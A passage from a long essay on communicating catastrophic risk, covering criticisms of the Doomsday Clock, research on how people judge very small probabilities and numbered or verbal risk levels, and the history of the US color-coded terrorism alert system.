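| 2026 | 85 seconds | Major powers had become more aggressive and nationalistic, and cooperation was collapsing |

The board may move the hand at any time, but it left the Clock at 100 seconds when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Bronson said members had already taken the rising tension into account in 2021. The Clock stayed at 100 seconds until January 2023, when the board moved it to 90 seconds, largely because of the war.

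A more serious omission is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the hand did not move. It next moved in 1963, away from midnight, after the two superpowers agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear technology, says in Kelvey's *Does the Doomsday Clock actually mean anything?* (2023) that the hand stayed put because one man decided the setting and the crisis ended before he could update it. At best, then, the Clock is a guide to slow-changing conditions such as treaties and arsenals, and people can't use it to judge the danger in a given week.

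### The arithmetic of the dial

The hand can't go past midnight, which represents the catastrophe itself. Langsdorf's choice of seven minutes therefore left her successors little room to move it forward, as Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* pointed out. They have much more room to move it back, and in 1991 the directors even set it outside the part of the dial that Langsdorf had drawn.

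The Bulletin has moved the hand 27 times, 19 toward midnight and eight away. If every move had been one minute, the Clock would now stand at four minutes past midnight. The board has avoided this by taking smaller steps, and it now counts in seconds. The four moves from 2020 to 2026 add up to 35 seconds, compared with 420 seconds for the single move in 1991, from 10 minutes to 17.

Without a defined unit, nobody can say how these steps compare. If every second stands for the same amount of danger, the one-second move in 2025 was 1/420 as important as the move in 1991. If the share of the remaining time matters instead, the 2025 move used up about 1% of what was left, while the 1949 move used up 57%.

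The Bulletin rejects both readings, stating in *Closer than ever* (2025) that the world is already so close to catastrophe that even a one-second move indicates "extreme danger". A year earlier, when the Clock stayed at 90 seconds to midnight, Bronson had warned that this was "not an indication that the world is stable". People learn little from a tiny move or from no move if both mean extreme danger. The top level of the nuclear accident scale has a similar weakness.

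Comparisons between decades are weaker still, because the 1953 setting did not include climate change or engineered diseases, while later settings do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has made such comparisons anyway. In 2018 it put the Clock at two minutes to midnight, "as close as it was in 1953", and in 2020 it called the world more dangerous than at any point in the Cold War.

Suppose that the yearly risk of nuclear war falls from 2% to 1%, and that a board which used to consider only nuclear war starts counting a second threat whose yearly risk has stayed at 1.5%. The total the board counts rises from 2% to about 2.5%, so the hand should move toward midnight even though neither threat has become more dangerous. Something like this may have happened in 2007, when the hand moved forward in the same year that the board first counted climate change. The Bulletin also cited North Korea's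 first nuclear test, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the move.

Simon Beard, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, defends the late settings in another way. He told Kelvey that the world may be no more dangerous than during the Cold War, but that it now needs more cooperation to deal with all its risks and is further from having it. This shortfall in cooperation is worth rating, but it is different from the level of danger, and the board switches between the two in its statements.

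### Objections and the Bulletin's replies

Scientific American's article criticized the "faux precision" of a clock that "doesn't actually measure anything". *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022), an essay by the coach of a team of Stanford undergraduates, reports that the students reached a similar view while preparing for an ethics competition. The team's captain, Sarah Yribarren, thought the board had considered the world situation carefully and then "put a number for the vibe". She wanted a codebook showing how many seconds each event had added or removed.

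The psychologist Steven Pinker has criticized the Clock as a device for generating dread. Bronson replied that Pinker should get to know the "painstaking and serious process" behind it. But the students had each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives without finding out how that process worked. When Vaidyanathan asked Yribarren what time she would choose, she laughed and suggested about four minutes to midnight, more than twice as far from midnight as the official setting. One student's guess isn't evidence that the board was wrong, but the board has published no method that would let her find the error in her reasoning.

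The Bulletin usually answers that critics are asking the wrong thing of the Clock. Its FAQ describes the Clock as "a metaphor, a reminder of the perils we must address". The Conversation's article makes the same defense more bluntly. It accepts that the settings are subjective and imprecise, calls the Clock "a vibe", and recommends that governments also carry out formal risk assessments.

Calling the Clock a symbol is a good answer to the demand for precision, since a warning symbol like the skull and crossbones on a bottle doesn't need units. But the Bulletin doesn't consistently treat the Clock as only a symbol. Bronson also told Esquire that it "represents the likelihood of a man-made global catastrophe", and in *It is two and a half minutes to midnight* (2017), the Bulletin described it as a "globally recognized arbiter". A board that wanted only a symbol would also have no reason to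 adjust it by a single second. Others read the Clock as a countdown, including the University of Chicago's news service. In its article *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the setting represents how much time humanity has left to avert catastrophe.

Another objection is that the Clock combines risks that have little in common. A nuclear war could begin within an hour, while climate damage builds up over decades. Anders Sandberg, then a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Live Science in 2016 that the Clock was probably easier to use when it covered only nuclear war. He also noted that the Bulletin did not explain how it counted possible future risks such as AI.

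Bronson concedes that the comparison makes experts uncomfortable, but says they at least make it together, after people from each field have argued their case. The Bulletin has described disinformation as a "threat multiplier" that weakens society's response to both nuclear war and climate change. Interactions like this are a reason to study the threats together, but they don't require a single clock time. The board's statements already discuss the threats one by one, without scores. The board could give each threat its own setting, much as some researchers propose separate hurricane ratings for wind, surge and rain.

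Critics also doubt that people can stay alarmed. "You can't live your life at 3 minutes to midnight," Sandberg said in 2016, and the hand is now less than half as far from midnight. Katherine Pandora, a historian of science at the University of Oklahoma, told Live Science that announcing an emergency is a good way to get immediate action. But she thought that asking one generation after another to feel a constant emergency was a contradiction in terms.

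Joseph Cirincione, a former head of the Ploughshares Fund, which finances work against nuclear weapons, believes the world really is seconds from nuclear catastrophe. But he worried in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026) that "the metric loses its power" when the Clock is so close to midnight. Alexandra Bell, who runs the Bulletin, answered that the Clock is a call to action and that "every metaphorical second counts". Asked how long this could go on, she said, "We go until midnight." Neither offered data on how audiences respond to the Clock.

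Some critics object to the Clock's politics. The American Spectator's *The Doomsday Clock Is Running on Politics, Not Science* portrays the Clock as an advocacy project that treats the United States as the chief source of instability. The magazine is conservative and the complaint is partisan, but the Bulletin does campaign. In its 2026 statement, it urges Congress to repudiate "President Trump's war on renewable energy". Cirincione, by contrast, worried that the board's wish to seem nonpartisan would stop it from discussing Trump's mental fitness. Campaigning is acceptable for a symbol, but it becomes a problem when people treat the Clock's setting as a neutral measurement, or dismiss the warning about nuclear weapons because they dislike the politics.

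### Evidence on accuracy, attention and action

No one appears to have published an experiment on whether seeing the Clock makes people's beliefs about catastrophic risk more accurate, but researchers have tested other nuclear messages. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* reports a survey experiment that compared formats for advice on preparing for a nuclear attack in a diverse national sample of Americans. Infographics worked best.

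In another experiment, researchers showed 750 people in the United States and 750 in Britain infographics about nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war, and then had them read fictional news of nuclear strikes. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16% lower in the United States and 13% lower in Britain than in control groups that read the same news without the infographics, SciTechDaily reported. Pictures can evidently change what people say about nuclear war, but these infographics explained a specific consequence that many participants may not have known about, and the Clock contains no such information. Researchers could run a similar test by showing one group the Clock, another the board's written reasons, and a third both, and then comparing each group's estimates of the risk with those of specialists.

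The Clock is probably best at attracting attention. Smith's *Setting the Doomsday Clock* (2015) reports that dozens of reporters came to the announcement in January 2015, and Cirincione says the Clock is probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world. Bell said in 2026 that traffic to the Bulletin's website was up, though 404 Media's article gives no figures. She also asked whether a plain statement by scientists would reach as many people. That seems unlikely, but apparently nobody has counted the coverage that follows each announcement or compared it with coverage of similar warnings without a clock.

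Such a study would be fairly easy. The Bulletin announces the time every January, whatever has happened, so a sudden rise in news stories or web searches that day would mostly be due to the Clock. Researchers could also check how long the rise lasts, and whether people read about the threats or only about the time. Even a large rise would not show that attention matches the risk, because a single time does not show people which threat deserves the most attention.

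The best-known attempt to link the Clock to behavior is a 1986 study by the economist Joel Slemrod, which tested whether Americans save less when nuclear war seems more likely. People who doubt that they have a long future have less reason to save for it. Slemrod added a measure of the perceived threat to a standard method for estimating private saving, using the Clock's setting in some versions and an index of press coverage of nuclear war in others. All versions showed a large and statistically significant effect, though Slemrod did not regard the tests as conclusive.

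These results don't show that the Clock influenced anyone. Slemrod used its setting as a stand-in for public fear, and the editors chose the setting in response to events the public also knew about. For example, they moved the hand forward in 1981, partly because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. An American who watched the invasion on television might have grown more afraid and saved less without hearing of the Clock. The hand also moved only 11 times between 1947 and 1984, so another slow change over those decades, such as wider pension coverage, could have produced a similar pattern.

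Later evidence supports the link between fear and saving but does not involve the Clock. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who expressed more fear of nuclear war were less likely to be savers, even after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. The Bulletin wants citizens to press their governments to reduce the danger, not to save less.

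There is little sign that the Clock has produced public outcry or radical change. Wellerstein told Kelvey that "it never has", but added that no awareness campaign has ever fixed a global problem alone. He said a fair measure of success is whether people write and talk about the Clock, which they do. Vuori (2010), in *A Timely Prophet?*, studied the Clock's resets as attempts to have the world treat a danger as a security emergency. He concluded that images can help or hinder such attempts, but that an image could hardly succeed without words to explain it, unless institutions already treated the danger as a security issue. He based this on his interpretation of the Clock's history, not on measurements of its audience. In 2022 Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin to study more systematically how the Clock affects public perception of nuclear risk, but no such study appears to have followed.

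## How people read small probabilities and numbered levels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make and use predictions, asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%. When the institute asked people from the same sample the question in a different form, the median was 1 in 15 million.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament the institute held in 2022 and the surveys that accompanied it. In the first survey, people gave a percentage. In the second, they saw ten events with known probabilities and then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million), and included dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000).

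| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. A government that believed the 5% estimate would treat extinction as its most urgent problem, but if it believed the chance was 1 in 15 million, it might spend more on road safety.

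The institute changed both the answer format and the examples at once, so the surveys can't show which change affected the answers. The format could have mattered because people asked for a percentage will probably type a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, while people filling in the X in "1 in X" can make the risk a thousand times smaller by adding three zeros. The examples may have mattered more, since the median estimate for extinction was slightly lower than the probability of the rarest event listed.

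Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thought these people may have had no idea how small the risk was, or may have used the bottom of the list to say "very low". If they only meant "very low", their answers weren't probability estimates and can't be used to calculate expected loss.

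The medians also don't show how much people disagreed. If 99 people out of 100 say 1 in 15 million and one says 10%, the median is 1 in 15 million but the average is about 1 in 1,000.

In the tournament, experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave percentages fairly close to the public's. By September 2024 the institute had not tried the second format on either group. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly a million, a 3% risk would become about 1 in 33,000.

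Separating the two explanations would require four groups of people. Two groups would give their answers as percentages and two as "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples first. Readers of the announcement proposed parts of this test, including a version that lists the same rare events as percentages.

### Looking for a better way to ask

Before the tournament, the institute's researchers called forecasting tournaments "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the later journal article on the results, also acknowledges that people have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events.

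People usually treat a tiny probability as zero but overweight it once someone asks them to think about it, according to Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. They called this a "Heisenberg effect" because asking the question changes the answer. After the tournament, they planned to test whether good forecasters can rank very unlikely events consistently, and whether they can estimate probabilities accurately in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true values. They also wanted to ask for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of being struck by lightning.

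The outcome matters for policy. According to the same plan, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger. This would give a risk a thousand times more weight because people are bad at estimating it.

Karger tried the comparison method on Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, and she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000. He said the right answer was around 1 in 50,000. The comparison made her estimate higher and more accurate, so examples of rare events don't always lower people's estimates.

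The exchange also shows how easily people forget what period a probability covers. A risk of 1 in 50,000 over an 80-year life is about 1 in 4 million per year, so Rodriguez's first guess would have been correct for a single year.

Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was then leading a large experiment on questions like these, which have answers the researchers can look up. A few hundred people had taken part, and some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers, but Karger did not yet know whether the difference would last. Even if it does, someone will have to argue that a method that works for questions about bee stings also works for questions about extinction. Karger suggested working up to the hard cases gradually, for example by asking about deaths from lightning fifty years from now, a question that past records help with but do not settle.

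Researchers can also fix the probability and ask for the amount. Instead of asking for the chance that a flood kills more than 1,000 people, they ask for the number of deaths that a flood has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Both answers are points on the same exceedance curve. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that individual forecasters' accuracy was more stable when they gave amounts (0.58) than when they gave probabilities (0.26). The study tested general forecasting, not forecasts of rare events, and the method can't help with extinction itself, which either happens or doesn't.

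### Overweighting, neglect and dread

The idea that people either ignore or overweight very unlikely events goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, two psychologists who studied how people choose between gambles. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992) they estimated how much weight a probability *p* gets in such choices:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^γ ÷ [*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ]^(1/γ)

They estimated γ at 0.69 for losses, which means a 1% chance of a loss counts about as much as a 4% chance should. The formula would make a one-in-a-million chance count like 1 in 14,000, but their gambles went no lower than 1%, so their data don't support using it for chances that small.

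People typically overweight an unlikely risk when they read about it, but tend to underweight it when they learn about it from experience. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read a description of the odds and 72% of those who learned them by sampling outcomes as often as they liked. Many of the people who sampled had seen the large loss rarely or never. A later meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap between description and experience, although its size varied with the kind of choice. Residents who have been through several weak hurricanes are in a similar position to the people who sampled.

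Dread may weaken the influence of probability further. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful electric shock. The median answers were:

| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability of an electric shock rose from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that people react to a frightening outcome mainly by imagining it, and that a shock is about as easy to imagine when it is unlikely as when it is nearly certain. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "probability neglect" and argued that it leads governments to overreact to vivid risks.

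The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In another experiment in the same paper, people preferred $50 to a kiss from their favorite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a project that tried to replicate 28 published findings with thousands of participants, failed to reproduce this result in 2018 and found a small difference in the opposite direction. The project did not repeat the shock experiment.

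McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, proposed a different explanation for the shock result. People can multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock gives them no number to multiply. They found similar insensitivity to probability for outcomes that aroused little emotion, as long as those outcomes weren't sums of money. If their explanation is right, putting a disaster's severity into numbers should help people take its probability into account, whereas on Rottenstreich and Hsee's explanation the fear would remain. A catastrophe rating that gives only a level and an alarming description could lead people to neglect probability for both reasons.

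### One in X, percentages and comparisons

Changing the format of a probability can change a decision even when everyone reads it correctly. In *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing an act of violence, and 21% of them refused to discharge the patient. Others read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, and 41% refused. The researchers suggested that "20 out of 100" makes people picture actual violent patients.

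Writing a probability as "1 in X" seems to make it look larger than the same probability written another way. In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities* (2011), Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a chance of 1 in 200 to be greater than an equal chance of 5 in 1,000. Sirota and colleagues repeated the work in 2014, combined the old and new results, and found a real but weaker effect.

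This could help explain the results of the extinction surveys. If "1 in 1,000" sounds more alarming than "0.1%", a person who wants to express a faint worry will need a larger X in "1 in X". But the effect in these experiments was a modest shift on a rating scale, and it is hard to believe it could change an answer by a factor of 750,000. The examples more likely caused most of the change.

People have trouble judging a small probability without something to compare it with. *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) described a chemical plant whose accidents could kill people living nearby. Different participants read that the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Their ratings of the plant's danger hardly differed, although the highest risk was a hundred times the lowest. People could tell the risks apart only when the researchers provided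 fairly rich context, with familiar situations such as car accidents placed at different points on the probability scale.

Research on other kinds of numbers supports this result. Christopher Hsee found in 1998 that people who saw one gift at a time thought a $45 scarf more generous than a $55 coat, since the scarf was expensive for a scarf and the coat was cheap for a coat. People who saw both together thought the coat more generous. Vonasch and colleagues (2023) repeated Hsee's experiments and called the replication "mostly successful". Someone who hears "level 3" may similarly judge it against the top of the scale, which would make a Torino 3 (out of 10) seem mild and a Category 3 hurricane (out of 5) seem serious, whatever the actual danger. In Mol's hurricane experiment, people were less inclined to flee an eight-foot surge when they could see that it was rated only 2.

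Even people whose work involves regulating risk can give a number that does not match their words. Karger recalled an interview in which a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was an optimist and then put it at about 15%, though most people would not be optimistic about a flight with a 15% chance of crashing.

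### What happens at a boundary

A numbered scale divides a continuous quantity into groups, and grouping items changes how people judge them. In an experiment by Tajfel and Wilkes (1963), *Classification and Quantitative Judgement*, people estimated the lengths of eight lines, each about 5% longer than the one before. When the four shorter lines were labeled A and the four longer ones B, people judged the difference between the longest A and the shortest B to be roughly twice its true size. People who saw no labels, or randomly assigned ones, did not exaggerate it nearly as much.

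Corneille and colleagues (2002) reproduced the effect with Belgian and American participants who judged lines in centimeters or inches. The exaggeration was stronger when people used the unit they knew less well. Few people are familiar with megatons or impact probabilities, so the boundaries of the Torino scale may influence them more than those of a temperature scale would.

For an asteroid like 2024 YR4, an increase in the impact probability from 0.9% to 1.1% raises the Torino level from 1 to 3, while an increase from 1.1% to 90% leaves it at 3. If people respond to asteroid levels as they did to labeled lines, they will overestimate the first change and may miss the second entirely. No one has tested this with the Torino scale, and people may respond differently to an asteroid because, unlike lines on a card, it can frighten them.

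People also read meaning into the direction of a change. In Hohle and Teigen's *Forecasting Forecasts* (2015), participants who were told that experts had recently raised or lowered a probability expected the next revision to go the same way. That expectation is mistaken if the probabilities are sound. A series of rising impact estimates, such as the one in early 2025, is therefore likely to alarm people more than the latest figure warrants.

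### Words against numbers

Verbal levels avoid suggesting false precision, and some people doubt that a one-off event can have a numerical probability at all. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. They also give the opposing view that every event is unique in some respects, and the question is which other events to compare it with.

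The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues tested these terms in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009). People read sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed. Their answers were much closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they could consult the definitions.

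Budescu and colleagues repeated the study in 24 countries and 17 languages and published the results in 2014 as *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*. They found the same pattern almost everywhere. When the numerical range appeared next to the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", people's interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions and varied less from person to person. The official texts of Torino levels 1 and 2 use only words, so readers have to guess the probabilities.

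Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating Environmental Risks*, found that people assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome it describes is more severe, so a "small chance" of a catastrophe sounds more likely than a "small chance" of a nuisance. Someone who reads a verbal rating may therefore count severity twice, once in the description of the damage and once in the probability they infer.

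Numbers also have an advantage after a forecast seems to fail. In *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2017) told people about an "unlikely" event that then happened. Forecasters who had given a number lost less credibility than those who had used only words. Before the outcome was known, the format had made no difference to their credibility.

### The cost of rounding

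A scale with few levels also loses information that good forecasters have. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, and colleagues measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They took 888,328 forecasts of world events from a tournament sponsored by US intelligence and rounded them to match common verbal expressions. One set was the seven terms that American intelligence analysts are supposed to use, in which "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%. They then scored the original and rounded forecasts against what happened.

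Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Superforecasters lost the most accuracy because more of their fine distinctions reflected real differences in likelihood. The loss did not depend on very high or low probabilities, on short horizons or on the choice of scoring rule.

The arithmetic explains why. The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy in such tournaments, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event's true probability is *p* and the forecaster states *r*, the expected score is

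*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second comes from stating the wrong number. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 22% chance, but has to say "unlikely", which readers take to mean 32.5%, the middle of the range. The expected score rises from 0.172 to 0.183, or about 6%.

For a very rare event, the same formula barely penalizes enormous mistakes. Stating 1% for a one-in-a-million event adds only 0.0001 to the expected score. Stating one in a million for an event with a 1% chance adds the same 0.0001, although this second mistake could leave a country unprepared for a disaster 10,000 times more likely than forecast. A logarithmic score penalizes the second mistake about eight times as much as the first, because it punishes forecasters heavily when something they called nearly impossible happens.

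Friedman's result is therefore good evidence against coarse levels for ordinary political risks, but much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The tournament's designers needed questions that would be answered soon and were neither near-certain nor near-impossible, so they chose ones whose probabilities were likely to fall between 10% and 90% (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, and his coauthors had criticized forecasting tournaments as a guide to rare disasters, and Tetlock and his coauthors replied in the same paper that the tournaments never had that purpose. They described the two research programs as complementary, since they wanted few false alarms while Taleb accepted many in order to catch dangers to whole systems.

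### What numbers do to confidence and choices

Another reason intelligence officials have often resisted numerical probabilities is that they fear a figure like 70% looks scientific and will make leaders too ready to act. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, using survey experiments with national security professionals.

In one part of the study, participants read assessments of the chances that risky actions would succeed, then decided whether to support them. Those who read numbers were less willing to approve the actions than those who read words, and more interested in gathering more information. The officials' fear was therefore unfounded for the people who receive estimates.

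In the other part of the study by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, participants estimated probabilities themselves, either in numbers or in words. Those who used numbers were more overconfident, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. The researchers thought training might correct this. Until it does, a numerical scale will probably increase overconfidence most among the least skilled assessors, whose figures look as precise as anyone else's.

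A range around the number can show this uncertainty, though officials sometimes avoid ranges because they expect them to reduce trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and less than a vague verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

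### Applying the results to ratings

These experiments support giving an asteroid's level together with its probability and a familiar comparison. At the peak of the alert over 2024 YR4, astronomers could have announced "level 3, a 3.1% chance of impact, or about 1 in 32", and added that an impact at least as energetic from some other object was slightly more likely over the same period. The percentage would have kept readers from taking level 3 as a 30% chance, and the comparison would have helped them judge whether 3.1% was a lot. Nobody has tested this combination on the public, so the evidence for it comes from studies of its separate parts.

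Most of those studies also used far larger probabilities than a global catastrophe is likely to have. Mr. Jones had a 20% chance of becoming violent, and the smallest chance of a shock was 1%. The chemical plant study is a rare exception. It used probabilities as low as 1 in 10 million, and its participants were the worst at telling risks apart. A designer should therefore expect ordinary readers to have more trouble with extreme risks than participants had in the other experiments.

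Comparisons need particular care when the number comes from judgment. Astronomers calculate the probability of an impact, so comparing it with lightning afterwards can't distort the estimate. In the extinction surveys, people saw the comparisons before they answered, and the list may have largely determined their answers. An organization that builds a rating from personal estimates would have to report the exact question, the answer format and any examples along with the result. It could also split its panel at random and give each half a different version of the question. If the answers differ by a factor of a thousand, a rating that moves one level for each factor of ten would move three levels because of the wording alone.

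## How alert levels lead to action or fail to

A person can read a warning level correctly and still do nothing. To act on an alert, people have to notice the level, believe it, know what protective action to take and decide that the action is worthwhile. Some people drop out at every step. If 80% of those who reach each step get past it, only about 41% act.

An organization can reduce the steps between an alert and action by adopting a rule that sets its response to a given level of risk. The asteroid warning network, for example, sends a notice when the chance of impact reaches 1%, and some AI developers try to do something similar with risk thresholds. But such a rule binds only the organizations that adopt it, and most alerts go to people who are free to ignore them.

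### Five colors for terrorism

The US government issued color-coded terrorism alerts from 2002 to 2011. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials had put out a series of warnings so general that the public complained. In March 2002 Tom Ridge, who directed homeland security at the White House, announced a standard scale, the Homeland Security Advisory System. It had five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). The level started at yellow, and a chronology by the Department of Homeland Security lists every later increase:

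| Period | Level and scope | Reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | Orange, nationwide | Possible attacks on the anniversary of September 11 |
| February 7–27, 2003 | Orange, nationwide | Reports of al-Qaeda plans against hotels, apartment buildings and similar targets |
| March 17–April 16, 2003 | Orange, nationwide | Expected retaliation for the invasion of Iraq |
| May 20–30, 2003 | Orange, nationwide | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco, and reports of possible attacks at home |
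| December 21, 2003–January 9, 2004 | Orange, nationwide | More intelligence reports about attacks around the holidays |
| August 1–November 10, 2004 | Orange, financial firms in and around New York and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
| July 7–August 12, 2005 | Orange, mass transit | Bombings in London |
| From August 10, 2006 | Red for flights from Britain for three days, orange for other flights | A plot that British police had just broken up |

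Officials never lowered the level to green or blue. They kept the country at yellow except for 93 days of nationwide orange and a few narrower alerts, so in effect they used a two-level scale. They also left air travel at orange from 2006 until the system ended. *National Terrorism Threat Level*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the difference between yellow and orange meant little to the public.

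People outside the government could not judge whether a change in the alert level was justified. Shapiro and Cohen, then at Stanford University, point out in their 2007 article *Color Bind* that the president's directive defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its potential gravity, but did not specify how much of either made a risk "high". An earlier government plan, from January 2001, had described the kinds of intelligence that would trigger each level. In 2002 the American Psychological Association objected that the colors mixed up probability and severity. It suggested separating them, so that yellow might mean a "low probability of a high-severity event".

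Without published criteria, officials could also change the level for reasons unrelated to the threat. When they lowered it from orange in February 2003, they cited a review of the intelligence and the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. An anonymous official told the press that the administration also wanted to be able to raise the level when the approaching war with Iraq began without going to red, which would have meant closing public facilities. Officials returned to orange 18 days later. The board that sets the Doomsday Clock also has little room to raise its warning when the clock is near midnight.

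### Who had to act and who had to pay

The directive applied only to federal agencies. States, cities and companies decided for themselves how to respond, and they could recover part of the cost only if they held certain federal grants. They also had little information about the threat they were paying to guard against. In a survey for a congressional advisory panel, 60% to 80% of state and local organizations wanted more specific information about the type, place and time of a possible attack.

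*Homeland Security* (2004), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reached similar conclusions from a survey of 26 federal agencies and 43 states and territories about three orange alerts. Most of the federal agencies said they always operated at high security and had few measures to add. States differed in the measures they took. Both groups said the lack of specific information made it hard to choose protective measures. The Department of Homeland Security had not written down its procedures for setting the level or telling others about changes. According to the Transparency Policy Project, 16 of 24 agencies in the survey heard about increases from the media before the department told them.

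Even officials who wanted to cooperate often didn't know what a color required. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what agencies should do at red, the highest level. Shapiro and Cohen also describe a major city that planned to evacuate into a neighboring state after a radioactive "dirty bomb" attack. The city had not told that state, which planned to close the highways during a red alert.

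More people noticed the color-coded alert levels than found them useful or acted on them. In March 2003, 73% of Americans in a poll could name the current level. Only 57% thought the system provided useful information, and 9% said they had changed their daily routine in response to alerts. Shapiro and Cohen took these figures from several polls, so the percentages don't all describe the same group of people.

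Officials seldom asked ordinary people to change anything, so the 9% is not necessarily a sign of failure. During the orange alert of December 2003, they advised the public to go ahead with holiday trips. Kenneth Allen, who headed a nonprofit that promoted better public warnings, asked Congress why nobody needed to act differently if the threat was credible and serious. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said the colors had taught Americans "to be scared, not prepared", according to ASIS International's *Napolitano Announces New Terror Alert System, Acknowledges Public's Role in Preventing Attacks* (2011).

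### Sharing the evidence or earning trust

Shapiro and Cohen argue that a government that can't order people to protect themselves must persuade them, either by sharing the evidence behind an alert or by earning enough trust that they act on the alert alone. They think the color system failed because officials did neither.

They express the argument with Bayes's rule, which shows how much an alert should change a person's estimate of the chance of an attack:

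P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alert)

P(alert) includes false alerts, so the more false alerts people expect, the less any alert should raise their estimate of the risk. If the alert covers *N* equally likely targets, each target's chance of being hit is the resulting probability divided by *N*.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack in any month, and that officials would issue an alert before 80% of attacks. An attack on its building would cost it $50 million, and extra guards for the month would cost $100,000. The loss it should expect during an alert, if it hires no guards, depends on how often it thinks officials issue alerts in months without an attack:

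| Company's belief about false alerts | Alert covers 1,000 buildings | Alert covers 20 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| In 5% of months without an attack | $7,000 | $348,000 |
| In 30% of months without an attack | $1,300 | $66,000 |

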